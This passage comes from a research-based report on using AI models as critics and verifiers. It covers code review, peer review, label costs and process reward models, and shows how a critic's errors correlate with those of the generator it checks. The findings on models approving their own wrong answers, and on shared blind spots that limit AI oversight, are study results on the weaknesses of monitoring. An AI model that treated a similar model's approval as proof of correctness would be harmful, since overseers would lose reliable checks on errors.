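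OpenAI addressed the last of these limits with an automated code reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this critic, which can search a whole software project and run code. It reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users.

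Earlier reviewers mostly saw only the lines that had changed. A change can look correct in isolation and still break a function in another file that depends on it. In human evaluations on open-source projects, GPT-5 found many important problems when it saw only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved the results further.

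Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

For example, suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, a comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. The comment is worth posting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typing error that would take only four minutes to fix later is not worth posting, even if it is certainly right.

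Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. The first figure is much higher than the 16.6% of AI suggestions that were adopted in the GitHub study, but it includes any change made to address a comment, even one that didn't follow a particular suggestion. Neither figure accounts for bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but they give no numbers, and other improvements could have contributed.

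They call over-reliance "a serious risk", since teams might treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Limiting false alarms makes this mistake more tempting. A reviewer that comments only when it is fairly confident will not report some of the problems it suspects, and the developer cannot tell whether the lack of comments means that the reviewer found the code sound. Separate settings for routine and high-risk code would help, and OpenAI lets developers adjust how much the reviewer reports.

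### Reviews of research papers

The CriticGPT study compared the model with paid contractors, and a specialist might have done better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, chose stronger human reviewers. Their 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help researchers improve a paper before submitting it to a journal. Experts wrote 134 reviews of these manuscripts between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 researchers who answered a survey about the review they received, 88% rated its quality as high or very high.

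Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript with only the paper and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, and again with web search and instructions written for an AI model. GPT-5.5, from another company, then compared each AI review with the human one. With web search, the AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) explains that in the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed.

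A model might be biased toward another model's writing, so three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, without knowing that a model had written it. According to EconoTimes, the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how useful a criticism seemed but could not easily tell whether it was true.

King and Worthington therefore also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. For the AI version without web search, 5.5% of assessments (57 of 1,039) found an error in a claim, compared with 15.9% (152 of 956) for human reviewers. A claim counted as an error only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews also kept their lead when the researchers compared reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten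 in the AI's style.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays several objections to the method. Almost all the papers were quantitative, a model had produced the list of qualities used to compare the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The list affects the detailed scores more than the editors' overall choices. The editors' possible lack of expertise is a more serious problem, because a specialist might see that a plausible criticism misses the point of a paper. Thirty judgments is also a small sample. Even so, the AI reviews probably did not win on style alone, since they had a lower error rate.

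King and Worthington say they did not measure revisions, so the study leaves open whether the AI reviews would improve the papers more. A researcher who receives a long list of sound but minor criticisms may improve a paper less than one who learns that the central comparison is unfair. The experiment also had no condition in which an expert checked and added to the AI review, so it cannot show whether doing so would have improved Claude's reviews.

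The study also did not test who should decide whether to publish a paper. Turner earlier proposed leaving judgements of novelty and feasibility to people, and now thinks this may have been too cautious when the aim is to help researchers improve a paper. But he argues that an accountable person should decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal. King and Worthington suggest that journals could require an AI review with each submission, along with a letter in which the researchers explain any disagreements with it. The editor would compare the submitted review with a second AI review, consult human reviewers in hard cases and decide whether to publish. People would then write fewer critiques but still decide how to act on them.

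### Flaws that reviewers miss

The claim check in King and Worthington's study measures how often a reviewer is wrong, but not how much the reviewer overlooks. Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to measure what reviewers overlook on 600 papers submitted to three machine learning conferences. They collected every flaw that human reviewers or any of five automated systems had reported, used a model to check each flaw against the paper, and merged duplicates. They could then calculate the share of this pool that each reviewer had found.

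Human reviews found 31.1% of the critical flaws on average, compared with 64.4% for Reviewer2, the best of the automated systems on this measure. The size of the lead depended heavily on the model that did the checking. On a subset of 150 papers, Loc and colleagues repeated the analysis with three such models:

| Model that checked the flaws | Critical flaws found by human reviews (%) | Critical flaws found by Reviewer2 (%) |
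|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 30.8 | 61.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 37.4 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.6 | 44.8 |

Even on the most favourable figures, Reviewer2 missed more than a third of the critical flaws that some other reviewer had found. Of the flaws that people raised, 83.6% were each reported by only one reviewer, so an additional reviewer can find many flaws that the others overlooked. This is the study's strongest reason for combining people and models, although adding a different model might bring some of the same benefit. All these percentages overstate how thorough the reviewers were, because the pool leaves out any flaw that nobody reported.

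Loc and colleagues recommend having a model list possible flaws and a person check the list. They expect this to catch more critical flaws without adding false ones, but they did not test it. They also argue that people should keep the final verdict, because only human reviews differed significantly between accepted and rejected papers. The share of critical flaws that human reviewers found was 4.9 percentage points higher in rejected papers than in accepted ones. But those reviews had helped determine which papers were rejected, so some difference was expected. Reviewer2's difference was slightly larger, at 5.8 points, but too variable to be statistically significant.

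In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested for missed errors more directly by inserting 145 errors into 55 conference papers. In one kind of error, the introduction might claim that a method was 2.5 times faster while the results still said 2.25. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found only 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Explicitly telling them to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%.

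The models also gave high scores to weak papers. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted papers 6.8, while both models' averages for text-only reviews stayed between 7.0 and 7.2. About half of those reviews described figures that the model had not received. Anyone using such a review as a guide would need to check its claims and look for anything it omitted.

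Both models are much older than the one King and Worthington used, and a current model would probably find more of the errors. Alharbi also did not ask people to find the same errors, so the low detection rates are not evidence that human reviewers would have done better. Still, the results show that a review can be fluent and detailed while missing a plain contradiction. The editors in King and Worthington's study had only the reviews, so they could not have noticed a missed contradiction unless the other review mentioned it.

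### Whether teams still beat a better critic

In the CriticGPT experiment, people improved on the critic by removing false alarms. This contribution shrinks as critics make fewer of them. Suppose a critic makes 1,000 claims, of which 300 are false, and a person rejects 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. The person removes 240 false claims and loses 35 true ones, which is a clear improvement for most purposes.

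Now suppose that only 55 of the 1,000 claims are false, close to the error rate of Claude's reviews. The same person removes 44 false claims and 47 true ones. The remaining list is more accurate but contains fewer real faults than the critic's original list, and the person still had to check all 1,000 claims. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A pointless change does little harm in a draft paper but could be expensive in a working payment system.

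The reviewer could save time by checking only some of the critic's claims. McAleese and colleagues found that when they prioritized answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, people were more likely to find a real problem and encountered fewer invented ones. This makes filtering the claims less work, but it doesn't help reviewers find faults that the critic never reports.

People have to look for the problems a critic misses themselves, and they may do this less when they start from the critic's list. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a paper on how journals should use AI reports, suggests that giving two reviewers of a manuscript the same AI report can lead them to repeat its mistakes and miss the same things. It may therefore be better to give the report to only one of them. A software team could try something similar by having one developer work from the critic's comments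 while another reviews the code without them.

No study described here compares a 2026 critic on its own with a person using that critic. People working with CriticGPT had an advantage over CriticGPT alone, but it was a 2024 critic that still raised many false alarms, and King and Worthington's experts worked without Claude. People may still be needed to decide what a paper or program is for and to take responsibility for releasing it. But if they can no longer tell the critic's true claims from its false ones, their approval adds little to the critic's check.

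## Do cheaper labels train an equally good critic?

Supporters and opponents of replacing human labelers disagree first about cost. Machine-made labels are far cheaper than human ones, but a critic trained on them may be worse, and its mistakes could cost more than the labels saved. The savings depend largely on the kind of human label being replaced, since a full reference solution can cost more than a hundred times as much as a quick rating.

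### What developers pay people to do

Developers pay people to write gold answers, mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, write critiques, rate answers, and audit samples of machine-made labels. Hourly pay varies widely. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train and assess AI models, advertised an average of $86 an hour in January 2026, with postings from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, an undated job posting, lists $50 to $140 an hour. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the early 2026 average for AI trainers of all kinds, including those who do simple labelling, at $31 an hour.

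The time per item varies even more. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) say in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* that writing a reference answer for a financial brief takes two to four hours. Finance professionals in their study took less than five minutes to compare three model-written briefs and comment on the best one. They earned $15 for ten critiques. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a 2026 price of about $1 or more for a single human preference, and sometimes over $10 per prompt.

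| Item | Time | Cost, at $86 an hour unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer for a financial brief | 2–4 hours | $172–344 |
| Short critique of a financial brief | Up to 5 minutes | Up to $7 |
| Critique of a program, as in the CriticGPT study | About 50 minutes | About $72 |
| Step labels for a ten-step solution | 10 minutes (assumed) | $14 |
| One preference rating | – | $1 or more (textbook price) |
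| Audit of one machine-written critique | 5 minutes (assumed) | $7 |

These figures leave out recruitment, training and quality checks.

The same textbook puts the price of a rating by a leading model at less than one cent, at least a hundred times cheaper than a person's. The gap was smaller in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.06 for a machine rating and $0.67 for a human one. The machine estimate assumed that GPT-4 would compare the two answers twice, once in each order, reading 830 tokens and writing 61 each time. The human estimate applied Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words to 304 words of reading. It did not include the cost of training annotators or the higher pay of experts.

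Cheap ratings can be inaccurate. In *HRLAIF* (2024), ranking nine answers to one prompt cost ¥0.32 with a model and about ¥150 with people, but the model's preferences on mathematics problems were right only 56% of the time. A more careful procedure with several stages, still using a model instead of people, raised accuracy to 80% and cost only slightly more, at ¥0.35.

Less accurate ratings do not always produce a worse model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a reward model trained on human ratings of summaries predicted further human ratings with 79.3% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for one trained on machine ratings. But when two models were trained by reinforcement learning, one with each reward model, people preferred their summaries equally often. The accuracy test also favoured the reward model trained on human ratings, since the test ratings came from people too.

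### Monte Carlo step labels

Step labels are tedious to buy from people, because one competition problem can take sixteen steps or more. The usual substitute is a Monte Carlo label. A model finishes the solution N times from the step in question, and a program counts the endings that match the gold answer:

label = (endings that match the gold answer) / N.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives 16 as the usual fixed value of N. Its method starts with six endings and adds more, up to 32, only while the estimate remains uncertain. Some developers train on the fraction of endings that match, while others count a step as correct if even one does.

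Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 of 200 kilometres, and a solution begins, "Cancel the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4." Cancelling digits is not a valid operation, and would wrongly turn 26/63 into 2/3. But 16/64 does equal 1/4, so all eight endings from this step might give the correct answer, 50 kilometres. The step would then get a perfect label, although a mathematics teacher would mark it wrong.

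*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways the labels can be wrong. A mistaken step can look sound because a strong model may correct the mistake as it finishes the solution. A weak model may fail even from a sound step, which makes the step look mistaken. A Monte Carlo label therefore measures whether one particular model can still reach the answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes these labels as highly sensitive to the choice of model.

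These labels cost much less than human ones, but generating them takes many tokens. With eight endings per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 endings. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 21,626 tokens for an average competition solution that is itself only 272 tokens long. At an assumed $0.50 per million tokens, that is about one cent, compared with $23 for a person who spends a minute on each of the solution's sixteen steps. Lu and colleagues reduced the total to 273 tokens by having a verifier read each solution once and marking a step as wrong if the verifier's confidence in the final answer fell by half or more. Models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

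### The same model trained on different labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of step labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each and tested the verifiers in two ways. On ProcessBench, a verifier had to find the first wrong step in flawed solutions and accept sound ones, and its score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two groups. In the other test, the verifier chose one of eight answers to each problem.

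| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench score | Chosen answers that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, eight endings per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A judge model with 72 billion parameters | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (the PRM800K collection) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The verifier trained on human labels was clearly the best of the three at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but slightly the worst at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step. Marking down such a solution is correct, but it lowers a verifier's score when only the final answer counts. Majority voting beat all three verifiers at choosing answers, with 66.2%.

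ProcessBench is the more relevant test for a critic, because useful feedback has to identify the error. However, the human labels covered different solutions from the machine labels, which may explain part of the human labels' lead. The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge-model labels avoids this problem, since both sets cover the same 860,000 solutions.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two machine methods, keeping a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. This reduced three million solutions to 1.5 million. A verifier trained on these scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels. It also had almost six times as much training data, and a much larger model had helped to label that data. But the extra data is part of the argument for machine labels, since developers can afford many more of them than human labels.

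Later in 2025, Ding and colleagues beat the score from human labels using only Monte Carlo labels. They adjusted each label according to how often the labelling model could solve the whole problem unaided, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 197,000 solutions. The model scored 59.1, compared with 56.5 when trained on PRM800K. Making the data took 374.5 graphics processor hours, which would cost about $1,100 at an assumed $3 an hour.

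The average hides a serious weakness on olympiad problems, where Ding and colleagues' verifier scored 45.9 and the one trained on human labels scored 50.7. Ding and colleagues' verifier also reported an error in 52% of the correct olympiad solutions, compared with 13% for the other. Its largest gains were on school mathematics, where checking is easiest. A developer who looked only at the average could therefore replace human labels and get a critic that raises four times as many false alarms on hard problems.

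All these scores are also lower than that of OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, which scored 87.9 in Zhang and colleagues' tests when simply prompted to find the errors. A developer with access to such a model may not need to buy step labels of either kind, unless a small critic would save enough in running costs to cover the price of the labels.

### Training without step labels or gold answers

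Monte Carlo labels remove the human step labels but still depend on gold answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure how probable a language model finds each sign. The score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ log p⁺ₜ, summed over the steps t before j,

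where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus. Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.3 after step 2 and 0.6 after step 3. The probability of a first error at step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with 0.10 for step 1, 0.11 for step 3 and 0.16 for no error. Step 2 has the highest score.

The method scores several solutions together so the model can compare them, and trains a verifier to prefer error positions with high scores. On ProcessBench, the verifier was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same model scoring solutions one at a time. When it chose among eight answers, it did about as well as verifiers trained on human labels. Training took 5.5 hours instead of 4.25 on eight processors, which adds about $30 at $3 per processor-hour.

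Gadetsky and colleagues had to correct one failure in the scoring. If every solution in a group received the same error position, the score could be high regardless of where the real errors were, because the model was copying the pattern. Their results are still strong evidence that a model can find errors better than it does when simply asked for a verdict. But the method can only draw out judgements the model already makes, and the tests covered mathematics.

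### Paying for critiques or only for votes

The comparisons of step labels all involved verifiers rather than critics. Ling and colleagues tested whether people's written critiques are worth buying when a model revises the answers. They collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals on answers to 520 questions about companies. For each question, the professionals chose the best of three model-written answers and described what they liked and what they would change.

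A language model then revised the answers in two ways. In one version it received a summary of the written critiques. In the other it received only the winning answer and the two losing ones, and had to work out for itself why people preferred the winner. Another 100 professionals rated the results for 50 questions without knowing how each version had been made:

| Version | Mean rating out of 10 | Questions on which it rated highest |
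|---|---|---|
| Original answer with the most votes | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised using written critiques | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised using votes alone | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original, but not significantly different from each other. The critiques led to more specific improvements, while the revision based on votes was better at removing irrelevant material. In one case it cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478.

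This is a weak test of what a careful critique can add, because about a third of the comments on improvements were blank or at most five words long. The votes may also have contributed little, and there was no version revised without human input to check this against. In other experiments, a request to revise, with no feedback, accounted for a large share of the gain.

After revision, answers that were first rated 9 or 10 fell by 2.2 points on average, while some of the weakest gained up to four. Some of this pattern is probably chance. With about ten ratings per question, an original that scored unusually high was partly lucky, so its revisions would tend to score lower even if they were just as good. Still, a developer could save money by first asking people which answers need work and paying for critiques of only those.

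### The limit on cheap audits

Somebody has to measure how often a critic is right, however it was trained. A judge model could do much of the checking, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose a critic's verdicts are right 80% of the time, and a judge assesses those verdicts with 80% accuracy, whether they are right or wrong. The judge will approve 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them, so the critic will appear 12 percentage points less accurate than it is.

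People can correct this by checking a sample of the same verdicts and measuring how far the judge is off. How much human work the judge then saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its assessments and the true ones. The saving factor is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example, ρ² is about 0.26 and the factor is 1.36. If an audit by people alone needs 1,000 checks, adding the judge still leaves people about 735 to do, even if the judge assesses millions of verdicts.

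Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. The saving factor is then at most two, so the audit still needs at least 500 human checks. In their experiments with real models, the factor almost always stayed below two. The exceptions occurred when leading models judged a much weaker one.

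A judge that is better than the critic can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes, it could cut the human checks to a quarter at best. The limit of saving half the checks also assumes that judging is about as hard as the task. If confirming a reported flaw is much easier than finding it, even a judge that is worse than the critic at finding flaws could save more than half.

None of this limits training, because a model can learn a useful pattern from labels that are often wrong. The model that Ding and colleagues trained scored 19.9 on ProcessBench when prompted as a judge, and 59.1 after training on noisy labels. An audit is different because it has to estimate one number without bias, and a judge's consistent mistakes shift that number however many assessments it makes. So a developer might train a critic without human labels, as DeepSeek did in its last two rounds, and still need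 people to measure how good it is.

### When an automated critic pays for itself

A critic has a fixed cost for its training data, computing and audit, and a small running cost for each critique. It pays for itself after

fixed cost / (cost of a human critique − cost of an automated critique)

critiques. Suppose a human critique costs $7 and an automated one $0.05, enough for 10,000 tokens at $5 per million. Suppose also that training costs $2,000 in computing and an audit takes 1,000 human checks at $7 each. The number of critiques needed to break even then depends mainly on the training data:

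| Training data | Fixed cost | Break-even, equal quality | Break-even, worse quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, gold answers already available | $9,000 | 1,300 | 4,600 |
| 10,000 human critiques | $79,000 | 11,400 | 40,500 |
| Machine labels, after paying for 2,000 gold answers at $258 each | $525,000 | 75,500 | 269,000 |

The last column adds an average of $5 to the cost of each automated critique, assuming that the automated critic's feedback leads to a bad final output 10 percentage points more often than a person's and that each bad output costs $50 to fix. If a bad output costs $70 to fix, the automated critic never pays for itself, no matter how cheap its labels were.

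OpenAI's code reviewer, which handles more than 100,000 changes a day, would reach every figure in the table within three days. A hospital department that sends 200 difficult letters a month would need more than four years to recover the cost of even the 10,000 human critiques, assuming equal quality. Higher expert pay would make little difference, because it raises both the cost of the training data and the saving.

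For a busy system, then, the price of labels matters much less than the difference in the quality of the final outputs. None of these studies measures that difference between critics trained on human labels and critics trained on machine labels. Researchers could measure it by giving several teams the same base model and the same budget, say $50,000, to spend on human critiques, machine labels or a mixture. Each critic would comment on the same new drafts, one generator would revise them all, and tests or blinded experts would judge the revisions. The comparison should also include a strong general model with no extra training, since it might beat every trained critic. The drafts would have to include work such as legal advice or letters to patients, where the teams would need to pay for any gold answers out of the same $50,000.

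## Do critics miss the errors that generators make?

A critic can only help with the errors it notices, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to how many it will notice. If a generator answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a verifier that approves every answer is right 80% of the time, but it is useless because it catches no errors. A verifier that approves 60 of the 80 correct answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones is also right 80% of the time, but every answer it approves is correct.

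Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure this difference as verifier gain:

gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

The gain estimates how much accuracy would rise if the generator kept trying until the verifier approved an answer. It is zero for the verifier that approves everything and 20 points for the other one. In tests on nine sets of problems, models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers, but they gained no more from checking their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to approve a wrong answer that they or a closely related model had written.

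### When generator and critic fail together

The chance that the generator makes an error and the critic misses it is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where p is the generator's error rate, q is the critic's failure rate and r is the correlation between their failures. The critic fails on a task if it would overlook a mistake there, whether or not the generator has made one. If the failures are independent, r is 0 and only pq remains. If they tend to fall on the same tasks, r is positive.

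If the generator errs on 20% of tasks (p = 0.2) and the critic fails on 20% (q = 0.2), an error gets past the critic on 4% of tasks when their failures are uncorrelated (r = 0) and on 12% when the correlation is 0.5. In every 100 tasks, the critic therefore catches 16 of the generator's 20 errors in the first case and only 8 in the second. Testing the critic alone would give a 20% failure rate in both cases.

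A less accurate critic can therefore be just as useful if its failures are less correlated with the generator's. With the same generator, a critic that fails on 35% of tasks with a correlation of 0.1 lets through about as many errors (8.9%) as one that fails on 20% with a correlation of 0.3 (8.8%).

The formula also shows that as models improve, critics may miss a larger share of the errors that generators make. Suppose the generator and the critic each fail on 20% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.3, and their successors each fail on 10%, with a correlation of 0.5. Undetected errors fall from 8.8% of tasks to 5.5%, but the share of the generator's errors that the critic misses rises from 44% to 55%.

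### What repetition cannot cure

Running the critic again takes little compute, but it only helps with errors that the critic has some chance of noticing. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors. The critic can't detect 30 of them because it shares the generator's blind spot, and it has an 80% chance of catching each of the other 70. On average, one pass catches 56 errors and leaves 44. If the passes are independent, about 33 errors remain after a second pass and about 31 after a third, and further passes can't bring the number below 30.

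Another critic might have no blind spot and a 56% chance of catching each error on each pass. After one pass it also leaves 44 errors, so a single-pass test doesn't distinguish the two critics. After five passes it leaves about two errors, while the critic with the blind spot still leaves 30. Developers who plan to run a critic many times should therefore test it over many passes.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves this limit in general. If a generator errs at rate a, and a fraction c of its errors falls in a blind spot that all the critics share, adding more of those critics cannot bring the remaining error rate below ac. With a = 20% and c = 30%, the floor is 6%. Lowering it requires something new, such as a tool, another source of evidence or a person with different expertise.

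Repeating the critique also adds false alarms. If each pass wrongly flags 10% of sound drafts, and the passes are independent, five passes will flag about 41% of them at least once.

### Models that check their own work

A critic should be most likely to miss errors when the same model made them, as when OpenAI uses its coding models both to write and to review. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this with six models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers collected wrong answers from all six and asked each model to judge them, without revealing which model wrote each answer. Every model was more likely to approve its own wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing its errors were.

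The odds that a model approved a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own than when it came from another model. A model that approved half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore approve between 70% and 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

Hiding the proposed answer did little to help. When the models answered the same questions from scratch, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues argue that checking is easier than answering only when it involves a different task. A person can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but to check which side of an image shows an abnormality, the model has to look at the same image again.

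They also ran a refinement loop in which the model's verdict and explanation guided its next attempt. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong, and the model judged them correct. It had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. These were fairly small models working on images, so a frontier model revising text would probably do better.

Some of these failures may be easier to fix than those caused by missing knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error in text from outside but leave the same error alone in their own output. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led them to correct more of their own mistakes, so they evidently had the knowledge to find those errors but had not used it. A fresh session or a different prompt could catch such errors, but no prompt will help a model that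 doesn't know the relevant fact.

A model's own errors are not always the hardest for it to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematical proofs step by step, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in proofs by Gemini. A bias towards its own work could explain Gemini's result but not GPT-5's. All three models in the test found errors by the weakest of them, Claude Sonnet 4, easier to spot. What looks like a shared blind spot may partly be that strong models' remaining errors are hard for anyone to find.

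### Similar mistakes across companies

An obvious remedy is to use another company's model as the critic. How well this works depends on how different the models' mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

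Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would choose the same option if their errors were independent. If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, they would both be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 3%, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a near tie from a firm disagreement.

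Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar to one another. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for this trend.

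They also had nine judge models mark free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a large Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues similarly found that a judge does worse on errors it could not have repaired alone.

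*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

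The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a critic will miss an error. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even people answering independently would agree on them more than a third of the time. The result still matters because a critic that reaches the same wrong answer as the generator will take it as confirmation, while one that reaches a different wrong answer has a reason to object.

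Adding more models brings little extra independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and the panel's effective number of independent votes was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The majority answer of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

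### Shared errors inside the models

Two models that give the same wrong answer might still differ internally. If so, a critic that reads a model's internal activity could detect errors that the model's written verdict misses. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this in November 2026 with 15 models from five families. The models judged whether fixed claims were true, and the researchers took each verdict either from the model's yes-or-no output or from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the model's internal activity.

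They used the joint failure formula to split the shared errors into those that independent mistakes would produce and those due to correlation:

| Source of the verdict | Expected if errors were independent (%) | Added by correlation (%) | False claims that both models accept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output | 9.3 | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| Probe | 5.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

Probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Pairing models from different families helped even less. It lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to measure the errors that two models share than to rely on their coming from different companies.

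Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of these they both also accept the true claim. The contradictions reveal those 6 errors. In the other 4, both models accept only the false claim, so their answers look like agreement on the truth.

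On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models' outputs accepted were false. Contradictions alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. A developer could use contradictions as a rough check before trusting two models' agreement, but passing the check would not show that the models' errors are independent.

The small benefit from mixing families seems to conflict with the results of Lu, Teehan and colleagues, who found larger gains when the verifier came from a different family than the generator. Their verifiers judged model-written solutions, so reasoning that resembled a verifier's own could persuade it. In their tests, verifiers were more likely to approve wrong answers from generators whose solutions were similar to theirs. Gorbett and colleagues used short claims from existing datasets, which makes this effect less likely, and they note that errors may be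 more correlated when one model judges another's output.

None of these studies tests written critiques. Goel's measure of similarity and Kim and Garg's agreement rates come from multiple-choice questions. Kohli's models chose labels, and Gorbett's judged fixed claims. The verifiers in Lu and Teehan's study and in Jin's read model-written answers, but their scores depend only on whether they accepted each answer. Two critics might both reject a draft but point to different faults. A critic might also miss a fault in a multiple-choice test that it would notice when reading a full argument.

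### A second model as reviewer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to critique. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts). Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total. Reviewers listed the problems they found, and a program matched their lists to the planted errors.

One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). With other runs of the same reviews, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

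The published counts also suggest that the two reviewers' misses were correlated. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. A second model therefore catches some errors that the first misses, but fewer than an independent reviewer of the same ability would.

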